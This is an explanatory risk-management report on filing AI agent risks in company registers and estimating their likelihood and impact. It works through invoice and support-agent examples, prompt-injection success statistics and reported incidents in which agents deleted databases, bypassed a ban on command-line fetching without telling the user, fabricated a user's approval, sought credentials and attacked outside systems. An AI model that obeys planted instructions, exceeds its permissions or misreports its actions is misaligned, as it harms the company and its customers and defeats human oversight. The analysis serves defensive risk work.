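A company can get most of the benefits of the five placements by writing one scenario for each cause, filing it where the owner can act, and tagging every entry that involves an agent. The table shows where each cause would usually go.

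| Cause | Usual category | Usual owner | What the owner can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misjudged task | Operational risk | Head of the business process | Task description, spending limits and approvals |
| Manipulation | Privileged access | Whoever controls access to the affected system | Permissions, and checks on sensitive changes |
| Stolen credentials | Privileged access | Head of identity and access management | How long credentials last, where they are and who can revoke them |
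| Runaway repetition | Operational risk | Head of IT operations | Limits on retries, spending and sub-agents |
| Unintended goal | Insider threat | Head of the insider programme | Monitoring, independent approval and suspension |

The risk that an agent pursues an unintended goal is the hardest to place. Insider programmes have experience with people who hide what they did, but many cover only people and may not have access to an agent's logs. In that case, whoever can suspend the agent and withdraw its model should own the entry.

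Supplier risk is the right category when the cause lies in a supplier's product and the company's best response is to change the contract, the product version or the supplier. If the company could prevent the loss by narrowing the agent's permissions, the entry belongs with whoever controls those permissions.

A separate AI entry is useful for faults shared by many agents that run on the same model, such as a fault introduced by a supplier's update. A head of AI may be able to move the whole company to another model, which the head of accounts payable can't do. Insurers have a similar concern. Infosecurity Magazine cites an executive at the broker Aon, who said insurers could absorb a single $400 million loss but not 10,000 related claims arising from one AI provider's error.

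The tag should identify the agent, its model and supplier, and whether the company or an outsider operates it. A risk manager can then list every entry involving a particular model, even when the entries have different categories and owners. The tag should only group existing entries, as a spreadsheet filter does, and must not record the same loss again.

Applying the rule to every combination of agent and cause could produce too many entries. A company with 20 agents and five causes would have 100. It can instead write one scenario for a group of agents with similar access and tasks, list the agents in the linked risk detail record, and leave out causes that could not lead to significant harm. For example, an agent that can only read public web pages and draft summaries may not need an entry for runaway payments.

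### Difficult cases

The PocketOS deletion began with a misjudged task, so the table would place it under operational risk. But the person in charge of the work might not have controlled the token that allowed the deletion. A token with narrower permissions would have prevented the loss, so the entry belongs with whoever manages the company's tokens. When the owner under the usual category lacks authority over the relevant control, the company should assign the entry to the person who has it.

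Some events combine several causes. In another of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, a group of agents plans work, retrieves information and carries out tasks. A small coordination fault makes the agents replan repeatedly and pass unclear tasks to one another until they strain the system's resources. Some agents then produce false information, which others accept. One agent selects a malicious or misconfigured tool, which sends harmful instructions back into the system and leads to unauthorised access to sensitive data.

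The rule would produce two entries. Overload from repeated planning belongs with IT operations, which can limit the number of attempts. Unauthorised access through a harmful tool belongs with whoever decides which tools the agents may use. Both entries are necessary because either event could happen alone. They should refer to each other because overload makes the choice of a harmful tool more likely. The estimated harm from the data access should appear only in the entry for unauthorised access.

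Sometimes the cause of an incident is hard to establish. Li notes in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* that after the agent OpenClaw deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, a director at Meta Superintelligence Labs, it was not straightforward to reconstruct exactly what the agent had done and why. The Australian Signals Directorate expects similar trouble when several agents jointly approve a payment, because each makes only part of the decision and the logs may be scattered.

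In such a case, the company can record the cause as unknown, set a review date, and assign the entry to whoever can suspend the agent. Morgan Lewis advises keeping logs of the system's instructions, permissions, decisions and human approvals to support insurance claims. An investigator would need the same records to refile the entry. If the logs can't establish the cause, the entry should list the inadequate logging as a vulnerability.

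### Two sample entries

The entries below concern one invoice agent at an imaginary company. They use NIST's fields, plus two for tags and related entries. The ratings are blank, and the costs are illustrative.

| Field | Manipulated agent | Agent that misjudges its task |
|---|---|---|
| ID | AP-14 | AP-15 |
| Priority | | |
| Risk description | An outsider sends an invoice containing hidden instructions. The agent can edit supplier records, and nothing outside the agent checks changes to bank details. The agent replaces a supplier's bank details with the outsider's. The next payment goes to the outsider, and the company still owes the supplier. | The company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. The agent's login to the service allows renewals, and its instructions do not mention them. The agent renews the subscription so that it can continue processing invoices.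 The company must pay for a contract that nobody with authority chose. |
| Risk category | Privileged access | Operational risk |
| Tags | AI agent; invoice agent; model and supplier; operated by the company | AI agent; invoice agent; model and supplier; operated by the company |
| Likelihood | | |
| Impact | | |
| Exposure rating | | |
| Response type | Mitigate | Mitigate |
| Response cost | $15,000 | $2,000 |
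| Response description | Remove the agent's permission to edit supplier records. Require a clerk to phone the supplier on a known number before changing bank details. | Remove the agent's right to renew the subscription. Send renewal notices to the purchasing manager. State in the task description that the agent may not enter into or renew contracts. |
| Risk owner | Finance systems manager (a named person, with a backup) | Head of accounts payable (a named person, with a backup) |
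| Status | Open; permission change due in two weeks | Open; new task description awaiting approval |
| Related entries | FR-3, payment fraud against staff, which excludes this loss | PU-6, unauthorised purchases by staff, which excludes this loss |

The finance systems manager decides which accounts can edit supplier records, and the head of accounts payable administers the document-signing subscription, so each can carry out the main response to one of the risks without asking another department. Neither response would reduce the other risk, so the company should keep the entries separate.

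The entries also differ in how far insurance could help. A crime policy might cover the payment to the outsider, although the company should check that the wording applies when the fraudster deceives an AI agent instead of an employee. The renewal involves no fraud and the company receives the service it paid for, so the company would probably bear that cost itself.

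## How does broad tool access change the likelihood?

Both sample entries for the invoice agent leave the likelihood field blank. Filling it in requires an estimate of how often an agent acts outside its task, and nobody has published such a figure for ordinary companies. Splitting the estimate into parts helps, because a company already knows some of them from its own records and extra tools affect each part differently.

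### Three parts of the estimate

In an example from *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management*, Quinn, Ivy and colleagues (2025) estimate a 70% chance that a criminal group will target a health information system and a 30% chance that the attack would succeed, which gives a 21% chance of a loss. Someone who doubts the 21% can check the first estimate against news about the group's activities and the second against tests of the system.

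That calculation treats the attack as a single event. An agent may carry out thousands of tasks a year, and any of them could go wrong, so its estimate needs a third part:

*Serious out-of-task actions per year = number of tasks × chance per task that the agent attempts one × chance that the attempt succeeds*

An agent may attempt a harmful action for any reason, including misjudging a task or following an attacker's instruction. The attempt succeeds if the action takes effect, such as when a database accepts a change. It fails if the agent has no suitable tool, another system blocks the request, or a person declines it.

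Open FAIR, a standard for measuring information risk that Quinn and colleagues cite, similarly separates how often threats act from how often they cause a loss. This distinction stops a company from discarding useful evidence. For example, if a payment system refuses an agent's unauthorised refund, the company can still learn about the agent from the attempt, even though it lost nothing.

### A support agent in three setups

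A hypothetical online shop uses an agent to answer customers' emails. The agent handles 1,000 cases a day, or 365,000 a year. All figures for this agent are illustrative.

- **Setup A:** The agent can read the current customer's record and draft a reply. A person sends the drafts.
- **Setup B:** The agent can read every customer's record and sends email itself.
- **Setup C:** The agent can do everything in setup B, issue refunds of up to $200 and change account details.

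An agent with more tools usually gets more tasks. Once the agent can issue refunds, the shop will probably give it the refund cases that staff used to handle. Each case may also involve more steps, and the agent could make a mistake at any of them. The example keeps the number of cases at 1,000 a day to make the setups comparable, so it understates this effect.

Tools also make attempted attacks more likely, partly because the agent reads more text from outsiders. In all three setups, anyone who can email the shop can try prompt injection. In setup A, the agent sees the planted text only when it handles the attacker's own case. In setups B and C, the agent can open any record, so it may read instructions an attacker left in an old message while it is helping somebody else. Outsiders also have more reason to try in setup C, because the agent can pay them.

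An agent can misuse its tools even when no attacker is involved. One with a refund tool may decide that an angry customer deserves $150, against the shop's policy. An agent may also use a powerful tool simply because it is available, as when Goel's agent used the command line for work that simpler file tools could have done.

Finally, tools give an attempt more ways to succeed. If five independent routes each have a 10% chance of working, there is a 41% chance that at least one works. Agents do look for other routes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a near-final version of the model that was instructed not to fetch web pages from the command line. The model still had command-line access, so when its web tool couldn't open a page, it fetched the page that way and didn't tell the user.

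### Why combinations matter

A set of *n* tools contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Three tools make 3 pairs and 20 tools make 190. A company that adds a tool to a set of 20 has 20 new pairs to consider. The number of pairs measures the work of reviewing an agent, not its likelihood of causing harm, because most pairs, such as a calendar and a currency converter, are harmless.

One combination to look for is reading private data, reading text from outsiders and sending messages. An outsider can write to an agent with these abilities, have it look up somebody's records and receive them by email. If the agent doesn't read outside text, the outsider has no way to plant instructions; if it has no private data, it has little to leak; and if it can't send anything, the data has no direct way out.

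Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives the example of an email with hidden instructions for an agent to forward a month of internal messages. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without knowing anything about their owners.

The support agent gains this combination in setup B. In setup A, it reads outside text, but the only private record it can open is that of the person who wrote in, and a member of staff sends the reply. In setup B, it can also open the other records and send email itself. Adding up separate estimates for the two new tools would miss most of the change in likelihood, because each tool is much more useful to an attacker when the agent also has the other.

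Setup C creates another dangerous pair of capabilities. A tool that refunds money only to the card used for the purchase is of limited use to a thief, but it becomes much more useful if the agent can also change where refunds go.

The steps in a combination can happen days apart. Goel warns that an agent's changes to files, databases and settings can affect later work. For example, an attacker might persuade the support agent to add a note to an account stating that the customer is entitled to refunds without checks. A week later, the agent might read its own note and treat it as shop policy.

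### From one case to one year

The table gives values for the three parts for the support agent. A serious action here is one the shop would have to repair or report, such as sending a customer's address to a stranger. The percentages are invented to show how the calculation works.

| | Setup A | Setup B | Setup C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases per year | 365,000 | 365,000 | 365,000 |
| Chance of an attempt per case | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
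| Chance that an attempt succeeds with no person involved | Close to 0 | 10% | 50% |
| Serious actions per case | Close to 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Expected serious actions per year | Close to 0 | 0.365 | 3.65 |
| Chance of at least one in a year | Close to 0 | About 31% | About 97% |

The figures for setup A are close to zero because the agent can do nothing on its own except read one record. A person might still approve a bad draft, but they would have had the chance to stop it. From setup B to setup C, attempts double and their chance of success rises fivefold, so serious actions become ten times as common. The chance of success rises because an agent that tries to grant a refund fails in setup B, where it has no tool for it, but succeeds in setup C.

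To get the expected number per year, multiply the number of cases by the rate per case. The chance of at least one serious action takes another step. If the rate per case is *p*, the chance that one case passes without a serious action is 1 − *p*. The chance that all *N* cases do so is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance of at least one serious action is:

*1 − (1 − p)^N*

In setup B, *p* is one in a million and *N* is 365,000. The chance of a year with no serious action is about 69%, so the chance of at least one is about 31%.

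If a register records only this percentage, high event rates look almost the same. If the rate in setup C doubled, the expected number of events would rise from 3.65 to 7.3, but the chance of at least one would rise only from 97% to 99.9%. Quinn and colleagues point out that a moderate event every week may be a greater risk over time than a rare major one. For an agent that handles many cases, the entry should therefore include the expected number as well as the percentage.

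### When every copy has the same fault

The formula for the probability of at least one serious action assumes the cases are independent, meaning a failure in one doesn't make a failure in another more likely. This is a poor assumption for an agent, because the same model handles every case with the same instructions.

Suppose the shop's serious actions all come from faulty model updates. A faulty update arrives in one year out of ten and causes 36.5 serious actions on average, while the other nine years have none. The long-run average is still 3.65 a year, but the chance of at least one in a given year is 10%, compared with 97% if cases were independent. The chance of 20 or more in a year rises from less than one in 100 million to nearly 10%. If the fault affected one case in a hundred, the shop would reach 36 serious actions within four days.

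Anthropic found a shared fault of this kind while training Mythos 5.1. Some training tasks showed the model a login screen without giving it a password, which rewarded guessing. Anthropic then built a separate test with different software, and all its production models tried to obtain credentials in 100% of the tasks. A model's average rate of overreach can therefore be tiny even if it overreaches every time in one situation. If the support agent used a graphical interface and its login expired one morning, it could try to obtain credentials in every case that day.

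The same attack can also work against many copies of a model at once, and sometimes against different models. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that some "universal" attacks often worked across models and scenarios. Attacks that succeeded against the more resistant models were especially likely to work against weaker ones, but the reverse was not true. A company that splits its work between two suppliers' models may therefore reduce its shared risk less than it expects.

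Real incidents have clustered too. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, all four incidents in which Claude models reached other organisations' systems occurred in tests built by the same outside partner. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company's website in four separate runs. Those runs are not four independent pieces of evidence about how often the model attacks outside systems.

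### How often prompt injection works

Researchers have measured prompt injection more thoroughly than any other cause of overreach. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) analyses a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to hijack AI agents. They succeeded 8,648 times, about 3% of attempts, and all 13 models failed at least once. The table compares these results with Anthropic's figures for Fable 5.1, which do not reflect the extra protections against prompt injection that Anthropic's products can use.

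| Test | Attempts allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public competition: 13 models, 41 scenarios | 272,000 in total | 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model |
| Fable 5.1: benchmark of 1,804 attacks chosen because they worked on several models | 1 | 0.1% chance of success |
| The same benchmark | 15 | 1.0% chance of at least one success |
| Fable 5.1: coding, with an automated attacker trained on the same 40 scenarios | 200 per scenario | 9.26% of attempts; at least one success in 31 of 40 scenarios |
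| Fable 5.1: coding, with a stronger version of that attacker | 200 per scenario | 56.87% of attempts; 38 of 40 scenarios |
| Fable 5.1: controlling a computer through its screen | 200 per scenario | 0.07% of attempts; 2 of 14 scenarios |
| Fable 5.1: web browsing, with attacks developed against an older model | 10 per scenario | 2.64% of attempts; 10 of 110 scenarios |

The results for this one model range from 0.07% to almost 57%, so a supplier's statement that its model "resists 99.9% of attacks" means little unless the buyer knows how the test was designed. The buyer should ask whether the attacker could adapt, how many attempts it had, and whether the percentage counts attempts or scenarios. In the screen-control test, the attacker succeeded in two of 2,800 attempts, but those two were in different scenarios, so one scenario in seven had a weakness.

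The likelihood of a successful attack also depends on the type of work the agent does. On the benchmark with 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 4.1% of the time when the agent controlled a screen, 0.3% when it wrote code and 0.0% when it called software tools directly. Calling tools directly is probably closest to what the support agent does. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test, but 17.8% of single attempts succeeded when it worked through a screen. The order can change with the model and the attacker, though. Fable 5.1 did better on screens than in coding when it faced adaptive attackers.

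The likelihood depends heavily on the choice of model. With 15 attempts on the benchmark, the most resistant model from outside Anthropic, Gemini 3.7 Flash, failed 9.2% of the time, and most of the others failed between 24% and 53% of the time. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because Gray Swan, which ran the benchmark, tested Claude with its standard blocking filters, while other developers' public services may or may not include similar protections.

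A model other than the one the company chose may also answer the agent's requests. When Anthropic's filters detect possible cyberattack material, they can pass a request for Fable 5.1 to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger attacker, about 64% of requests went to Opus 4.8, and all the successful attacks were among them. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests, and none of those attacks worked. The likelihood estimate should cover every model that may handle the agent's tasks.

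An older result shows how quickly a good score can become outdated. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025) describes tests of an agent built on an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. NIST staff then worked with the UK AI Security Institute to develop attacks for that model, and the best of these succeeded 81% of the time on tasks not used in developing them. The agent had not become weaker, but the first test had measured its resistance only to known attacks.

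NIST also found that five harmful tasks had an average success rate of 57% on one attempt and 80% after 25. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance, success within 25 attempts would have been almost certain. Opus 4.6 shows the same pattern, with a failure rate on screens that reached only 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Attacks succeed easily in some scenarios and fail in others however often the attacker tries, so a formula that assumes independence would overstate how much repeated attempts raise the chance of success.

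### How often agents overreach without an attacker

Less evidence exists about agents that overreach on their own, and most of it comes from AI developers monitoring their own staff's agents. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 worked around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single model responses). In one case, the model needed the user's explicit approval to delete something and made up a quotation from the user giving it. Anthropic also reported a rate below 0.01% for Opus 5. It found that both models were trying to finish the user's task, not pursuing a separate goal, so most of these events would fit a register entry for misjudged tasks.

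Figures for more specific behaviour can be lower. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on the model Claude Mythos Preview, reports unauthorised data transfers in fewer than one in 500,000 completions (0.0002%). According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents over five months, and none reached the highest severity level. That monitoring did not cover the tests in which agents broke into Hugging Face.

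Even these small percentages could add up to many incidents, because the support agent produces so many completions. If each case takes ten completions, the agent produces 3.65 million a year. A rate of 0.01% would then mean 365 workarounds a year, and a rate of 0.0002% would mean about seven unauthorised data transfers. The reported rates are upper limits, so the true numbers could be far lower. Many of the recorded workarounds were also minor, and safeguards blocked some of them. But the numbers could also be higher, because monitoring can miss incidents and a shop's customers are more likely than a developer's own staff to try to trick an agent.

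An estimated incident rate can depend more on the denominator than on the number of incidents. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic's July review covered more than 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests. The four known incidents give a rate of roughly one in 35,000 records, although one of the four was found only in a later, wider search. Using the 481 million records in that search gives roughly one in 120 million.

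Neither figure applies to the support agent, which has no instructions to attack anything. Anthropic considers the same behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, but it found that Mythos 5 still took offensive actions after researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the targets were real. The low likelihood in ordinary use may therefore depend more on what people ask the model to do than on its caution once it has started.

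### Why a test result is not a yearly frequency

A prompt injection test estimates how often an attack works once somebody has made one, because every run contains an attack. Most emails to a support inbox are ordinary customer questions, such as where a parcel is, so the company still has to estimate how many attacks it will receive.

Suppose 100 of the support agent's 365,000 cases each year contain a serious attempt at prompt injection. At the benchmark's success rate of 0.1%, the shop should expect one success every ten years. At the stronger attacker's rate of 56.87% against the same model, it should expect about 57 a year.

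Neither rate is obviously the right one. Anthropic describes its adaptive tests as deliberately generous to the attacker, who trains on the test scenarios and gets hundreds of attempts. Real attackers don't usually know the details of a company's agent, and repeated attempts may expose them. But a fixed benchmark can understate the risk, as NIST's jump from 11% to 81% showed. A shop that pays $200 refunds automatically should probably assume that attackers will adapt, because they can open an account, try different wording and see what works.

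The harmful task in the test also has to resemble the one in the register. NIST's five hijacking tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting files, and their success rates varied widely. A company that uses the average rate for an entry about stolen customer records may badly overestimate or underestimate the likelihood.

### Giving a range without good data

The three parts of the estimate differ in how uncertain they are. The number of tasks is in the company's logs. Staff can measure much of the chance of success without waiting for the agent to misbehave, by using its credentials to request a $201 refund or open a record unrelated to the current case and checking whether the system refuses. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about how often the agent will attempt such actions.

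A short trial period puts only a loose limit on the rate of serious actions. If an event has not happened in *n* independent cases, a common rule of thumb puts the upper limit of its rate at about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. A month without a serious action covers 30,000 cases, so the rate could still be as high as one in 10,000, or about 36 a year. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the shop would need three million clean cases, which would take more than eight years. Even then, the result would hold only if the shop kept the same model and tools throughout and noticed every serious action.

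Published incident reports don't show how many tasks agents carried out in total, so a company has to assume a number to estimate how likely an incident is. For example, agents deleted two databases, one at Replit and one at PocketOS. If agents with similar access carried out between 10 million and 1 billion tasks over the same period, the reported rate would be between one deletion in 5 million tasks and one in 500 million. If companies reported only one deletion in 100, the highest estimate would rise to one in 50,000, which is 10,000 times the lowest. Incident reports are therefore better for deciding which scenarios to include than for estimating their likelihood.

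A wide range is still worth recording. According to an international standard on risk assessment quoted by Quinn and colleagues, working through the numbers can improve understanding even when the data are poor. For setup C, the shop might estimate that the agent attempts a serious out-of-task action once in 500,000 cases at the low end and once in 50,000 at the high end, and that half of the attempts succeed. That gives 0.365 to 3.65 serious actions a year, and a 31% to 97% chance of at least one. If the shop considers the two ends equally likely and needs a single percentage for the register, it can average the two chances to get 64%.

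The range and its assumptions belong in the linked risk detail record. For the support agent, the record might read: "We expect 0.4 to 4 serious actions a year, assuming 1,000 independent cases a day and the current model. A fault in the model or its instructions could cause dozens in one week. Estimate again if the model changes or the agent gets a new tool." If the shop later connects the agent to its delivery system, whoever approves the connection can see that the old estimate no longer applies.

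## How much harm can an agent with many tools do before it is stopped?

The impact field needs a separate estimate because a serious action could cost the online shop $150 or expose every customer's address, and the estimate of 0.4 to 4 such actions a year covers only frequency. The impact depends on what the support agent can reach, how long it can continue and how much of the damage the shop can undo.

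### Three measures of reach

OpenAI's enterprise guide, published in August 2026, uses three measures to compare agents. The reachable surface is the data and systems an agent can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can reach. The effective blast radius is the harm that remains possible with the enforced controls in place. The maximum completed effect is the worst result the agent can cause before a person or a separate program must decide whether it may continue.

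The table applies these measures to the three setups of the support agent, assuming that the shop has 200,000 customers.

| | Setup A | Setup B | Setup C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable surface | The current customer's record; draft replies | Every customer's record; any email address | The same, plus refunds and account details |
| Effective blast radius | A harmful draft that an employee sends without noticing the problem | A leak of up to 200,000 records; false emails in the shop's name | The same, plus wrongful refunds and stolen accounts |
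| Maximum completed effect | An unsent draft | A leak of all the records | The same leak, or refunds that continue until somebody notices, whichever is worse |

In setup A, the agent might draft a reply promising a customer $5,000, and a hurried employee might send it. That harm belongs in the blast radius because human approval sometimes fails, but it isn't a completed effect of the agent, since a person made the final decision.

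The worst outcome changes most between setups A and B, when the agent gains access to all the records and the ability to send email. Serious actions are ten times as common in setup C as in setup B, but the worst of them may still be the same leak. The shop should therefore record leaks and wrongful refunds as separate scenarios, since a new tool can change the estimate for one without changing the other.

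Instructions don't reduce the blast radius. If the shop tells the agent in setup B to open only the current customer's record, a leak may become less likely, but the agent can still open all 200,000 records. To reduce the blast radius, the shop would need to make the customer database reject requests for any other customer's record.

Requiring approval before sending also doesn't control what an agent reads or what it does with that information elsewhere. OpenAI describes an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies for a person to approve. The agent has already read the sensitive records before anyone reviews the draft, and it might disclose them by another permitted route. If the shop gave the agent in setup A access to every record as background, the shop would need to assess that access separately, even though an employee still sent every reply.

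The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Setup B already goes beyond that advice.

### Mapping what an agent can reach

A map starts with a list of the agent's tools. The table shows five steps for completing the map, with hypothetical results for setup C.

| Step | What to list | What the shop might find |
|---|---|---|
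| 1 | The identities the agent can use | Its own service account; an email account; the login of the employee who built it |
| 2 | The tools each identity can call | Record lookup, refunds and account changes; email; everything the employee can open |
| 3 | The data and systems behind each tool | Customer records; the payment provider; the addresses that receive password resets |
| 4 | The other agents that trust its output | A fraud-checking agent that reads account notes; a warehouse agent that ships replacements |
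| 5 | The credentials it could obtain on the way | Passwords that customers put in emails; a key in an old help document |

Running an agent on an employee's login, as in the first row, is a common problem. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), which describes the concerns of people who govern AI in companies, notes that agents usually run with their creators' access. If a senior administrator builds the support agent, it may inherit payroll access that nobody intended it to have.

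The third step requires looking beyond a tool's name to what the tool lets someone do. A clerical-sounding tool such as "Change account details" can let an outsider take over an account if those details include the customer's email address. The outsider persuades the agent to replace the address, then requests a password reset.

The fourth step covers systems that the agent can't open itself. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that compromising one agent can also affect any agent that fully trusts it. The support agent has no access to the warehouse, but if it writes a false note about a lost parcel, the warehouse agent could send a second laptop.

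Each credential found in the fifth step is a new identity, so the mapper returns to the first step and continues until a full pass finds nothing new. For example, the agent that deleted PocketOS's database started in a test system, but a token it found in a forgotten file gave it access to the whole account. Abdelwahab of Railway, which hosted the database, explained in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the token had the widest scope available, covering everything in every workspace. Railway also offered tokens for a single project, but its process for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious.

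*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that operators be able to bound what a single run can access and destroy. The five steps can provide that bound for an agent with a few fixed tools. For an agent that can run code and find software flaws, the map shows only the minimum it could access or destroy, as the intrusion into Hugging Face demonstrated.

### Access that grows one approval at a time

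Permissions granted by different departments, or months apart, can combine into access that nobody approved as a whole. If the shop approves record lookup in January, email in March, refunds in June and account changes in September, it ends up with setup C through four small additions to an agent that had worked well so far.

Access can also grow without a request. OpenAI points out that a connector (software that links an agent to another service) may be read-only today and later be updated so that it can change records. If the shop reviewed the connector only when it was new, the agent could gain that ability without approval.

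A dangerous combination of permissions is harder to see when it is spread across several agents, because no single account holds all of them. In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) argues that least privilege remains necessary but doesn't cover what agents can do together. Under "least autonomy", a reviewer also considers which other agents each agent can influence.

Parisel's method starts by arranging the company's resources in a tree, with the whole company at the top, then divisions, departments and individual resources. The distance between two actions depends on the smallest part of the company that contains both resources. If that part is *D* levels below the top, then for actions on different resources:

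*distance = sensitivity multiplier × 2^−(2D + 1)*

The multiplier ranges from 1 for ordinary resources to 2 for the most sensitive. In Parisel's example, finance and engineering both belong to operations, which is one level below the top. The distance between a sensitive action in finance and one in engineering is therefore 1.75 × 1/8, or about 0.22. For two sensitive actions in different teams within finance, it is about 0.05. Parisel calls this distance a "compositional blast radius", but it measures how widely an agent's power extends across the company, not how much harm the agent could do.

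The next stage links the agents. One agent can influence another if it writes to something the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages. Parisel counts the link if the distance between their relevant actions reaches a threshold set by the company. An agent's effective autonomy then includes its own actions and those of every agent it can influence, directly or through others.

The reviewer looks for three dangerous patterns in these links:

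- An agent can approve another agent's access and also influence what that agent does.
- An agent can influence the agent that approves its own access.
- A chain of influence connects parts of the company that policy keeps separate.

Parisel tried the method on an invented company with ten agents and six cases. In one case, a requesting agent writes the evidence that a deciding agent reads before releasing something to the requester. The requester's own actions span a distance of about 0.05. Including the decider's actions raises this to 0.22, well below the example's per-agent limit of 0.5. A reviewer who checked only the per-agent limit would pass both agents, but the method flags the pair because the requester can influence the decision on its own request.

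The support agent could form a similar pair with the shop's fraud-checking agent. Suppose the fraud-checking agent reads account notes before it approves refunds above $200. The support agent writes those notes, so it could supply false evidence for a refund it couldn't issue itself. The support agent's own $200 limit would then understate how much it could cause the shop to pay.

Parisel constructed the example to contain these patterns, so it shows how the rules work but not how many real problems they would find or false alarms they would raise. The method doesn't account for time or the order of actions, and it assigns no distance between reading a database and deleting it. Its sensitivity labels don't cover financial loss or loss of service. The method can help a company find missing scenarios, but it can't supply the dollar figure for the impact field.

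A company would also have to repeat the last three of the seven steps in Parisel's procedure whenever permissions, resources or approval rules change. Those three steps calculate the links and check them, while the first four describe the company's resources and policies.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) addresses the related problem of agents that delegate work to sub-agents. It gives each resource a harm score between 0 and 1 and each agent a budget, which shrinks as the agent acts. For example, an agent that has used 0.3 of a budget of 0.5 can no longer use any resource with a score above 0.2. The paper proves that, in a single chain of delegation, a sub-agent can never have a wider reach than the agent that delegated to it. If an agent started ten sub-agents at once, they would need to share one budget, or their combined harm could exceed the limit. The result also depends on the scores, so a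 company that scores its customer database too low will underestimate the harm an agent could do.

### A record of what an agent may do

A company can't notice that an agent's access has grown unless it knows what the access was before. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) proposes a standard record based on the software bill of materials, which lists the components in a program. It records what an agent is allowed to do: its tools and their side effects, credentials, memory, level of autonomy, approval rules, links to other agents and logs. A reviewer can compare two versions of the record to find what the paper calls "authority drift", such as a new tool that can delete files or the removal of an approval step.

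Dutta and Moharir filled in the record for 13 open-source agents, including AutoGPT and OpenHands. Seven combined high autonomy with powerful tools. The researchers treat this combination as a reason to review an agent first, not as a finding that it is unsafe. The agents' logging was weak. Coding agents averaged 34.6 out of 100 for how well an investigator could reconstruct an incident, and agents that answer questions from document collections averaged 21.0.

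The researchers then made 33 changes to the records, such as adding tools, widening permissions and turning off logs. Their software detected every change and identified its type, but each change altered a field that the software was built to compare. The test doesn't show whether a company would notice a change that nobody had entered in the record.

Dutta and Moharir scored each agent's risk by two methods. The methods ranked the agents in a similar order (a correlation of 0.73) but gave the same label, such as "moderate" or "high", only 46% of the time. A company could use the scores to decide which agent to review first, but shouldn't copy the labels into its risk register.

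The record would fit well in the linked risk detail record. If the shop had kept such a record for the support agent, whoever approved account changes in September could have seen the access granted in January, March and June.

### How quickly the harm grows

Suppose a fault makes the support agent issue 20 refunds of $200 a minute. The loss is:

*refunds per minute × amount × minutes until the refunds stop*

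Suppose a fault makes a shop's AI agent issue 20 mistaken refunds a minute, each for $200. The shop loses $4,000 a minute. If somebody stops the refunds after 10 minutes, it has lost $40,000. If the fault starts in the evening and nobody notices for 8 hours, the agent issues 9,600 refunds and the shop loses $1.92 million.

The agent stays within its $200 limit because the limit applies to each refund separately. No independent decision comes between one refund and the next, so the maximum completed effect is the total that the agent can pay before something stops it. Someone who read only the permissions might mistakenly put it at $200.

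The loss may also be limited if the payment account runs out of money or the refund tool accepts only genuine purchases that the shop hasn't already refunded. The fault would be easy to notice, since the agent normally handles about 0.7 cases a minute. The shop should base its estimate of the loss on its own arrangements, including whether anybody watches the payment system at night.

A fault that is hard to notice can continue for much longer and still cost less. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the false police tip. If the support agent issued one wrongful $200 refund a day for 72 days, the shop would lose $14,400, less than the faulty loop would cost in four minutes. Estimating the total harm therefore requires both the time to detection and the rate of harm.

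The loss may continue after the shop switches off the agent. OpenAI explains that stopping an agent and revoking its access are separate operations. Ending a task may leave a token valid at another service, and revoking a credential doesn't stop work already under way. If the agent had placed 500 refunds in the payment provider's queue, the shop could lose another $100,000 after shutting it down. The time in the formula should therefore run until payments stop.

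No employee could have intervened in the nine seconds it took to delete PocketOS's database. For harm that fast, risk assessors should assume the action will finish and focus on whether the company can reverse it.

### What the company can undo

The table shows how far the shop could reverse some of the support agent's actions.

| Effect | Can the shop reverse it? | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
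| A wrong delivery address | Yes, if it kept the old one | Parcels already sent to the wrong place |
| A wrongful $200 refund | Sometimes | Money that the recipient doesn't return |
| A deleted record | Yes, if it has a separate copy | Changes made since the last copy; time offline |
| A customer's address sent to a stranger | No | The stranger still has it |

Whether an action can be undone can depend on how it is performed. When a person deleted a storage volume through Railway's dashboard, they had 48 hours to reverse the deletion. The PocketOS agent used Railway's programming interface, where, according to Abdelwahab, deletions were immediate and permanent. A risk register entry that described Railway's deletions as reversible, based on the dashboard, would have been wrong for the agent. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the programming interface.

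The delay only helps if the company notices the deletion in time. If an agent deleted an archive that staff open once a month, the 48 hours would probably pass before anybody looked.

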